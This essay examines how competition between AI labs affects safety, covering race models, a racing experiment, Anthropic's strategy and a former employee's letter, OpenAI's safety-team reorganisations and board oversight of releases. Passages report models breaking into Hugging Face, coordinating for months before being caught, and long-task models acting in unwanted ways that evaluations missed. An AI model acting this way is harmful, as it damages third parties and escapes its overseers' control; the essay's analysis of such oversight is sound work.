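More teams mean more danger here. When the teams know everything, a larger field makes it likelier that somebody is close behind the leader. When they know nothing, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so a team that cuts its precautions is taking a risk it will probably never face. (There is an exception. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than corner-cutting, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field.)

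More surprisingly, knowing more about rivals can make a team less careful. A leader that can see a rival just behind it knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know its position can't judge when taking less care would help it win. AI labs are probably closest to the bottom row of the table, since they publish test scores with each launch and rivals can try the product the same day, though they know less about each other's unreleased models. Keeping those models secret might reduce the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to build the trust that would lower enmity.

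The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, so they aren't forecasts. The modelled race has a single finish line, whereas real labs release new AI models every few months and several of the best are on sale at once. A lab in the model can't learn from a small accident or lose customers over one. Safety work always slows it down, though in reality some of that work, such as training an AI to follow instructions, also makes the AI more useful. In the model, a narrow lead, a hostile rival and a crowded field each make labs less careful, and the direction of these effects carries over to real labs better than the percentages do.

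### When companies can agree to be careful

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask when companies could escape a race like this. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and Brundage is the policy researcher who resigned five years later. They describe the race as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them took care, but each expects to gain by taking less. In the worst case, the companies take so little care that even the winner barely benefits, and they finish in roughly the same order as if they had all been careful.

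Drug companies also gain a lot by reaching the market first, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for failures. On this account, competition becomes a problem when it harms people whose losses cost the company nothing, but it isn't harmful in itself. A price war, for example, is a collective action problem, but customers benefit from it.

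They give several reasons to expect that in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and the company that built it may not know either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay, so a company has little financial reason to care whether an outcome is very bad or catastrophic. They also assume that being first is worth a lot. They admit that this may be false, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries latecomers have done better. If a company can do well in AI without being first, most of the pressure disappears.

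Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone takes care, and lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a company that keeps its word loses little when a rival breaks its own, and if the rival gains little by doing so. Cooperation here only means that every company maintains an acceptable level of safety work. They can still compete over everything else.

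The conditions about cheating suggest starting with short delays. A lab that holds a model back for two weeks loses little if its rivals carry on, but a lab that gives up a year of training might never catch up. Labs should therefore find it easier to match each other's short delays than to agree on a long one. Rapid progress makes even short delays harder to arrange. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid development is closer to a game that companies play once than to one they play repeatedly, and a company that doesn't expect another round has less reason to keep its word.

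OpenAI published their recommendations as its own in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which lists four strategies: communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, more transparency, and incentives to meet standards. More transparency need not conflict with the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. A lab can show outsiders how it tests its models without telling rivals how good the next one is. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a thorough report on a model's dangerous abilities also reveals a lot to competitors about its useful ones.

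### A race between paid players

Such theories assume that competitors respond to each other's carelessness. Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people do this in an online game, with 338 participants in the main analysis (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, July 2026).

The researchers paired the players at random and told each to act for a company racing another for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move gained 1 step and an unsafe move gained 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds and players couldn't plan around a known final round. Players could see their rival's last move, position and accumulated risk.

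An unsafe move also earned 1.4 more units of play money in that round, whatever the rival did. The player with the most steps won a much larger prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. Only winners risked a "setback", which wiped out their earnings from the whole race. The risk grew with the player's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

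At the two higher risk levels, the game is a collective action problem of the kind Askell and colleagues describe. Two players who always play safe can each expect 59 units from an average game, compared with about 27 units at the 60% level and 7 at the 90% level for two who never do. But a player whose rival always plays safe can win the whole prize with a single unsafe move, which in a nine-round game carries only a 10% risk even at the 90% level. There is little dilemma at the 10% level, because two players who never play safe can expect 61 units each, slightly more than two who always do.

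Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a player's general taste for risk, as shown by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither hypothesis held. After the first round, players in both groups made the unsafe choice 56% of the time. The researchers then added the 10% group because behaviour in the first two hadn't matched their model. Players in that group made the unsafe choice 64% of the time.

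The more interesting results are exploratory, meaning they weren't predicted in advance and are more likely to be coincidences. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move just after their rival had made one. In the most detailed models, the coefficient is about 0.6, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A player with a 50% chance of moving unsafely after a rival's safe move would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe one.

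The size of this effect depends on the statistical method. In the preregistered type of model, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the coefficient is only 0.28 (about 1.3 times the odds), just short of the usual standard for significance. This estimate may be too low. The researchers matched players at random, so if some pairs became much more reckless than others, the two players may have made each other more reckless, and a separate baseline for each pair would hide some of that influence.

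The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one model, when both players had just moved safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. In an almost identical model that left out the player's first-round choice, the effect was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant. In a simpler model, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, but that result was also uncertain. The rules also gave trailing players a reason other than fear to gamble. Only winners could suffer a setback, so unsafe moves carried no risk for a player who was going to lose anyway.

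The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. That would require a comparison group that played alone or against a less threatening opponent. The players also risked only their own money, whereas a lab's mistakes can hurt people outside it, so a lab may have less reason for care than the players did. But a lab also has reasons for care that the players lacked, since it can be sued, its staff can resign in protest and its customers can leave. Labs also can't watch each other's precautions. They see a rival's launch date and system card but have to guess how much testing it skipped, which could make them more or less suspicious than the players were.

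The game does support the idea that people respond to a rival's risk by taking risks themselves. Ordinary people seemed to do this even over a couple of pounds, and lab managers face the same temptation with far more at stake. The game also gives a reason to doubt that penalties alone would solve the problem. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made reckless play much more expensive but had no measurable effect on how people played. If managers are similar, assurance about what rivals are doing might reduce risk-taking more than a larger fine would.

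### The case for staying at the front

In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's approach in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised the company (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for everyone else by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He says he has learned repeatedly that such practices are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Calvin attributes a blunter version to Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place", and lists it among his complaints. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled that comment, among others, better.

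Part of the case is that some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, and a lab without one must study weaker models or ask a competitor for access. Outside evaluators who work on site at a lab are a partial alternative, but they usually can't retrain the model to test an idea, which a lab can do freely with its own models.

A leading lab can also set norms. If the company with the best model accepts a costly safeguard and keeps its customers, its rivals can no longer say that the safeguard would ruin them. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly hostile analysis on the forum LessWrong, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

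CA23 also grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Amodei's main example is SB 53, a California law that lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework. He says that Anthropic played a key role in it when regulation was very unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But such influence is worth having only if the company still wants strict laws once it is ahead, and Calvin's example casts doubt on that. Anthropic had shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law, in return for federal rules that Calvin thought made it far too hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

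One argument is that competition can reward care, because businesses will pay more for a model that does what they ask and doesn't embarrass them. Askell and colleagues describe the same incentive in ordinary markets, where buyers avoid unsafe products and failures damage a company's reputation. The incentive works best for everyday reliability. Amodei's own evidence suggests that it works badly for the gravest risks, because he lists Anthropic's strong safeguards against biological weapons among the steps that were "very costly to us commercially". Customers weren't paying for that protection, which mostly benefits people who aren't customers.

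Amodei's list of costly steps is still good evidence that a lab at the frontier can sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. Besides the safeguards and the law, it includes support for export controls, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that these steps cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. Calvin's list, by contrast, includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei calls these ordinary business. They probably are for a lab that intends to stay at the frontier, but a company with commitments that large needs a great deal of revenue, which it gets by releasing models.

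The model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how the strategy could increase risk. Suppose enmity is 1 and one lab leads by 0.6, so it takes precautions of 0.6. A new, more careful lab enters and overtakes it by 0.2. The newcomer can take precautions of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80% even though a more careful lab now leads. The newcomer would reduce the risk only if it led by more than 0.6. CA23 makes a similar objection without the mathematics. It argues that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause, and use its lead for alignment research, but that on current trends the lead will be less than a month.

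A defender of Anthropic could reasonably answer that the model holds fixed the things a race to the top should change. Cheap, proven safeguards reduce what a lab loses by being careful, and a law like SB 53 limits how far a rival can cut safety precautions. In the model, every team also understands the danger. If the lab that would otherwise lead doesn't believe in the danger, it will take fewer precautions than its lead allows, so a careful lab with a small lead could be an improvement. This last argument, however, depends on a low opinion of the other labs' judgment.

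### A former employee's answer

That dependence is the main subject of *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, an open letter that Shaya Zarkesh published at the end of November 2026. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, researched how to train models to use computers, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before writing the letter. Zarkesh (2026) says that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that its staff are altruistic, and attributes the trouble to the reasoning that sincere people adopt. Zarkesh argues that if employees believe their lab is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and almost any compromise that keeps it ahead starts to look justified. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would make a decision that might cause it to fall behind.

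Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to research making models more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually it came to see progress towards recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better versions of itself) as desirable. Zarkesh says competitive pressure also weakened safety policies, and cites Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

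The other example is directly relevant to the argument about customers. Anthropic decided to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it stores none of a business customer's exchanges with the model, and then reversed the decision. Stored exchanges help a company investigate misuse, but many businesses strongly prefer that nobody keep them. If Zarkesh is right about why Anthropic reversed the decision, customers were pushing against a safety measure, whereas a race to the top requires them to push for safety.

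The letter is most original on Anthropic's view of its rivals. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly on the grounds that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. According to Zarkesh, this gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI and Sam Altman, because the better they look, the harder it is to defend Anthropic's own speed. The incentive also affects individuals. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to consider that work done with pride might have made the world worse, and didn't see the full extent of this "motivated reasoning" until after leaving. In the terms of the race model, a belief that justifies racing also keeps enmity high, which leaves the leader little room for safety. Askell and colleagues gave a related warning in 2019, that treating companies as driven only by profit can be self-fulfilling.

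Zarkesh gives Anthropic a good deal of credit, including for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent decision to delay training its next frontier model, but still judges it negatively overall. Zarkesh believes Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by improving the best models, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's (a technique called distillation). Zarkesh also thinks the company's hawkish attitude to China and rival labs has made cooperation harder between labs and between countries.

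Zarkesh helped to run research at Anthropic and so is a good witness to how people there justified decisions, and the letter is hard to dismiss as a grudge. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's effect on the world, because OpenAI and Google had strong reasons to race before Anthropic had a competitive product, and nobody can observe how fast they would have gone without it. Zarkesh's views also changed during three months of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, who can share a bias just as colleagues can. Still, Zarkesh's willingness to doubt work that Zarkesh had been proud of makes the account more credible.

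Other critics have gone further. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement from a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technology leaders, timed for Anthropic's coming sale of shares. The coalition accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. Nate Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res and has long argued that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, is less sure than the coalition that the race itself is indefensible. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he thinks that anyone who accepts that responsibility has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require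 it, and that Anthropic's leaders aren't doing so.

Several labs say they want to slow down together so that safety research can catch up, which would require a shared measure of progress. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that labs normally guard closely. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would respond in kind. The disclosure makes more sense as an attempt to build trust than under the race model alone, where it looks risky because rivals learn more precisely how close they are. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's view that without such trust, a lab's good example has little influence on competitors, which would be a serious problem for the race to the top.

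The letter acknowledges that perplexity is only a rough measure of how much harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may favour it because it suits OpenAI's competitive position. Zarkesh expects people to find reasonable objections to any measure, and fears that Anthropic will struggle to tell its reasonable objections from its self-interested ones.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the letter publicly. Amodei's reply to Calvin, a month earlier, defends the company's record of costly choices but doesn't address the charge that Anthropic needs to distrust its rivals. The company did respond to OpenAI on perplexity. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, while arguing that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. These objections are reasonable, and Zarkesh had already conceded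 some of the same points, so we can't tell from them whether self-interest played a part. Publishing the figures is some evidence that Anthropic can return a rival's gesture, though accepting a limit that left OpenAI ahead would be a much harder test.

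## What happened to OpenAI's safety teams after their leaders left

OpenAI closed three of its safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026. In the summer of 2026 it reorganised a fourth, Preparedness, so thoroughly that the Financial Times reported its end. The four teams did very different work, and only Preparedness had the job of testing new models for catastrophic risks, though press reports tend to list them together as a single pattern of decline.

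OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. The company stopped looking for a successor and replaced the trust and safety division with three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a note from The Verge. Safety Systems would work on deploying advanced models safely, Superalignment on AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of new models. OpenAI added the other two teams in the table separately.

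| Team | Purpose | Size | Leaders | What ended it | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment (July 2023 to May 2024) | Controlling AI smarter than people | About 25 at the end | Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike | Both leaders left | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness (to Oct 2024) | Advising on readiness for AGI | No figure | Miles Brundage | Brundage left | Economic research to the chief economist, some projects to Mission Alignment |
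| Mission Alignment (Sept 2024 to Feb 2026) | Promoting OpenAI's mission | Seven | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI closed it and gave Achiam a new title | Other teams |
| Preparedness (from late 2023) | Assessing catastrophic risks from new models | No figure | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Disputed | Separate leads for each type of risk |

Only Superalignment and AGI Readiness collapsed after a leader resigned. Achiam stayed at OpenAI for five months after Mission Alignment closed, and Scandinaro moved to another job inside the company.

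### The promise of 20%

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it warned that a superintelligent AI might try to kill or enslave people. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to that. It got far less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reset every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had a part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

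It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which became a smaller part of the total as the company bought more. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 300 a year later, the promised 20 units would come to 5 a year if spread evenly, less than 2% of the later total. According to Tech Brew's summary, a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 put the team's share at about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. That may well have been a flagrant breach, but it could fit a very generous reading of the promise.

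The refusals are harder to excuse, because a company that meant to keep its promise had good reason to approve extra requests from a team so far below its share. OpenAI also closed the team after ten months, so it could no longer make up the shortfall with a large delivery in the fourth year.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began, which bears on its cause. Five said it got worse after the failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, while a sixth said the team had been short from the start. Sutskever had supported the attempt. He never returned to work afterwards and had no further role in directing the team, although he did not formally leave until six months later. The sources described him as the only member with enough political capital to win arguments over computing power.

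If the five are right, this is the best evidence from OpenAI that losing a senior person can hurt a safety team. On their account, Leike spent his last six months at OpenAI without the support of Sutskever, a co-founder, so his trouble getting chips doesn't show that such support was worth little. But executives may have stopped trusting the team because it was associated with Sutskever, who had just tried to remove the chief executive. In that case the failed dismissal caused the damage, and an equally senior successor might have fared no better.

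OpenAI told the remaining Superalignment staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. So closing the team didn't directly reduce OpenAI's capacity to test its products, and the company at least intended to expand that capacity.

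The harm may have come later. Superalignment's best-known experiment, from December 2023, had a weaker model control a stronger one, and one source told Kahn that the shortage held back more ambitious ideas. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was struggling to control models that pursued long tasks in ways nobody wanted, a problem close to the one it had hired the team to solve. Two more years of well-funded research might have helped, although some of the researchers continued similar work on other teams.

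### Teams that didn't test models

Brundage's team, AGI Readiness, was an advisory group. Fortune (2024) reported that when he left in October 2024, he said some of its staff would move under the chief economist but didn't say where the rest would go. OpenAI lost a group that could tell executives things they might not want to hear, which matters but is different from losing people who run evaluations.

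The Mission Alignment team's work was even further from testing models. Altman announced the team in September 2024, the same day Murati announced her departure. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team the successor to Superalignment. That seems wrong, because a TechCrunch report quoted on the website Ftrain describes a team that communicated OpenAI's mission to the public and to its own employees. Seven people with that job couldn't have replaced 25 researchers working on how to control superintelligence, and closing the team shows little about how well OpenAI tests its models.

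Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, gave OpenAI's side in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, from The Verge's live coverage, he described groups working on guardrails and evaluations, the Preparedness Framework, alignment, the written specification of how models should behave, and investigations. He said other teams were doing some of the research previously done by Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

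"Some" is vague, and Kolter's total of 200 can't be compared with Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI had 16 people left working on AGI safety in August 2024, because Kolter's total includes people who handle the misuse of current products. A company could easily have more safety staff than ever while fewer people study the dangers that worried Kokotajlo.

### The heads of Preparedness

Preparedness is the team whose decline would matter most for evaluations. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT. *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that the team would be one of the company's most important for reducing the risk from AGI. A reader asked in reply whether senior management would listen if the team concluded that OpenAI should stop its AGI research, and wrote that the safety team was "just along for the ride"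 if they would not.

OpenAI moved Mądry to a job on AI reasoning in July 2024. A former senior employee later said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there who had any power. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan, an early member of the team, managed its daily work. Candela gave up the post in about March 2025.

OpenAI then distributed preparedness work among several teams and put governance under the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that advises on launches. The group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at the company for five years. This arrangement looks a lot like the one that caused an outcry sixteen months later, in August 2026, but it drew much less attention.

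OpenAI later decided to hire a head of preparedness after all. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Altman advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus equity and warned that it would be stressful. Two months later OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Scandinaro wrote that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it!" (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). The Next Web reported that by August 2026 the job had changed to studying the implications of AI that can improve itself.

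None of the three heads lasted a year, and the post seems to have been empty for about ten months between the second and the third. All three moved to other work inside OpenAI, so poaching by rivals doesn't explain the turnover. OpenAI had itself hired Scandinaro, a safety researcher, from a rival. Frequent changes of head would make it hard for anyone in the post to build the standing that Sutskever once had, even if the testers below stayed the same.

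### A new safety chief

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had a broader job than the heads of Preparedness, covering the alignment of OpenAI's models as well as the preparedness evaluations. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 and took the post in 2024, when Lilian Weng left. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported on 10 July that Heidecke was leaving too. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head.

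Heidecke left after a reorganisation that may have contributed to his exit. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams and Jain would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research, whose title would become vice president of research and safety.

Chen gave speed as a reason for changing who supervises safety. He wrote that "we are training models at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had shortened greatly, and that coordinating safety work was harder than ever as a result. He doesn't mention competitors in the quoted parts of the memo, but he is a senior executive linking the pace of releases to safety supervision more directly than outsiders usually can.

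Jain took charge as several other experienced people were leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Agarwal and Achiam among the departures, along with Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. It also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. The company was dealing with the Hugging Face break-in at the same time.

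### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as part of streamlining the company before selling shares to the public. Altman had been telling employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

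CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports Brockman's explanation that stronger models needed more robust safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". It also repeats a remark by one of the newspaper's sources about "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company wasn't focused enough.

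OpenAI rejected the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told reporters, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for having repeated the claim and said it understood that Scandinaro's removal as head was the only change. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its article but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

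In both accounts, Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness, different people lead the work on different risks, and the work continues. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's statement doesn't contradict the newspaper's description of who is responsible for what. OpenAI added that the people leading the work report to Jain.

Accounts differ on whether the testers still form a group. Engadget understands that the same people still work together and have lost only their leader, while the Financial Times reports that they now belong to teams with other jobs. OpenAI's statement identifies a chain of command but does not settle the question. Brockman's references to restructuring and deeper integration are hard to reconcile with a single personnel change, unless he meant July's wider reorganisation.

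Preparedness no longer has its own head, so it is no longer a standalone team, whatever OpenAI calls it. The larger safety organisation is headed by Jain and has been part of the company's research side since July. OpenAI has therefore not shut down its catastrophic risk work, but more has probably changed than one job title.

### Separate teams and embedded staff

The argument for embedding safety staff predates this dispute. Two weeks after Superalignment's leaders resigned, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them" relationship. The team's struggle for chips fits that description, because it had to ask research executives for chips that their own projects also needed, and the executives had little to gain by agreeing.

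Embedding safety staff should also be faster. Chen wanted them to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. When a lab releases a model every few weeks, managers will be tempted to save time by hurrying a separate team that starts its tests at the end.

The effect on expertise is mixed. A cyber specialist who works alongside the engineers building a model's hacking defences will probably write better tests than a generalist in another department. But some dangers span specialities. The models that attacked Hugging Face combined skill at breaking into computers with a tendency to do things nobody had asked for, and according to The Next Web they worked together for months before anyone caught them. A cyber team might have measured the skill and an alignment team the tendency, without either seeing how dangerous the combination was. Jain now has to make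 that connection between teams alongside every other part of the job.

The greatest weakness of embedded safety staff is their lack of independence. Critics told TNW that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. Glaese is responsible both for making research succeed and for the people who may find that a new model is unsafe. Her role creates a conflict of interest, even though she may handle it scrupulously. A separate team isn't necessarily independent either. Superalignment had its own leaders and a public promise from the company, but it depended on other executives for its budget.

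Somebody also has to defend a test result that threatens a launch. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and company leadership decides. The Next Web exaggerates when it argues that a named team used to "own" the decision that a model had reached Critical, and that regulators and staff therefore knew whom to question afterwards. A bad result can still reach leadership without depending entirely on Jain or Glaese, but a head of preparedness could insist on it with more authority than a specialist whose manager also wants the model finished. The outside assessors who began working at OpenAI in November could help, since their careers don't depend on its managers. Their pilot has procedures for resolving disputes and publishing findings.

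For a company that launches models as often as OpenAI does, embedded staff are probably better at noticing problems early, but a separate team is better placed to insist that they be dealt with when a launch is near. A separate team has become more valuable now that OpenAI's models have begun to reach the levels at which the framework requires the company to hold them back, yet OpenAI has moved towards embedding its staff.

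### Evaluations before and after

The system cards provide no clear evidence that OpenAI dropped or delayed an evaluation because a safety leader had left. Several changes happened around the time of a departure, but the order of events usually suggests another cause.

The most suspicious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card about three weeks after Candela left Preparedness. OpenAI said the model wasn't a frontier model. It also released a new version of its Preparedness Framework that week. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new version dropped a promise to test models specially trained to do better in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The new version also covers only three fields and leaves out persuasion, which was one of the risks in the first version.

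Those changes reduced what OpenAI committed to test. But a spokesperson said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework, so his departure is a poor explanation for what it left out. OpenAI had also been late with a system card while he was in charge, releasing Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before it published the card, in which it called the tool a frontier model.

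OpenAI also gave its models unwelcome ratings while it had no head of preparedness. In December 2025, it warned that its coming models might be rated High for cybersecurity, and by the time it announced Scandinaro's appointment, it had given a new coding model that rating. Most of the testing must have happened before Scandinaro arrived.

OpenAI's safety tests had gaps even when Preparedness had a head and a team. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations based on the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions before restoring limited access. The missed failures and the fixes both came before the reported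 break-up of Preparedness, as did the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders were already questioning OpenAI's ratings that month. The company was treating GPT-5.6, its newest released model, as High for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that if a model could escape onto the internet and attack another company without counting as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the definition of Critical might require a more serious break-in, such as taking deep control of an operating system. So the rating may have depended as much on the framework's wording as on the quality of the testing.

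After the change to Preparedness, OpenAI became stricter in at least one case. It slowed work on Astra in early August and ran more evaluations before confirming the model's Critical rating, the company's first, on 1 September. OpenAI said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions suggest that OpenAI could still assess its models.

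That doesn't show whether the new arrangement works as well as the old one, since staff could have done much of the groundwork while Scandinaro was still in charge. OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision. If the specialists now under Jain pressed for it, splitting up responsibility did little harm in the first serious test. But if the decision relied on work the old team had finished by July, the new arrangement wasn't really tested until a later model.

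## Whether boards and staff can still contest a release

OpenAI's chief executive can approve a launch over the objections of the people who tested the model. The testers can then speak publicly, take the problem to an outside evaluator, or hope that the board steps in. Directors and staff have tried all three since 2023. Quiet requests from the board seem to have worked better than open confrontation, though outsiders know much less about the requests.

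### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Four directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid" with them but gave no example. They ran the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, so they had the legal power to replace him, and their duty was to the non-profit's mission, not to investors.

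McCauley gave fuller reasons in a video deposition that jurors saw in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, she described lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints about Altman from OpenAI's senior leaders. The board depended on its chief executive for information about the company, and she said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what he told them. Sutskever had sent the board a 52-page memo that made similar accusations.

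The directors lost the dispute within five days. They told employees almost nothing about their reasons. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Greg Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to both men and to anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned under a new board made up of Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only previous director to keep his seat.

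The letter doesn't show whether its signers believed the accusations against Altman. Sutskever signed it three days after voting to dismiss him. Mira Murati also signed it, and she later testified that Altman had told her something untrue about a safety review. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had thought his return was the best way to keep the company from falling apart. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

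A board that replaces a chief executive can't make the staff stay. The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft also weakened the safety case for keeping Altman out. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so researchers who moved there could have continued the same work with no non-profit board above them. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have decided that bringing Altman back was less dangerous.

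Employees could in principle use the same threat of mass resignation to stop a launch. It would take far more of them than have ever resigned over safety at one time, and probably another company ready to hire them all. A few employees resisted the pressure to sign the 2023 staff letter. *OpenAI #8*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), summarises Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of refusing to sign.

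### Testimony about safety reviews

A law firm that investigated the dismissal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. Trial testimony suggests that the two overlapped, because the directors' distrust extended to what Altman said about safety reviews.

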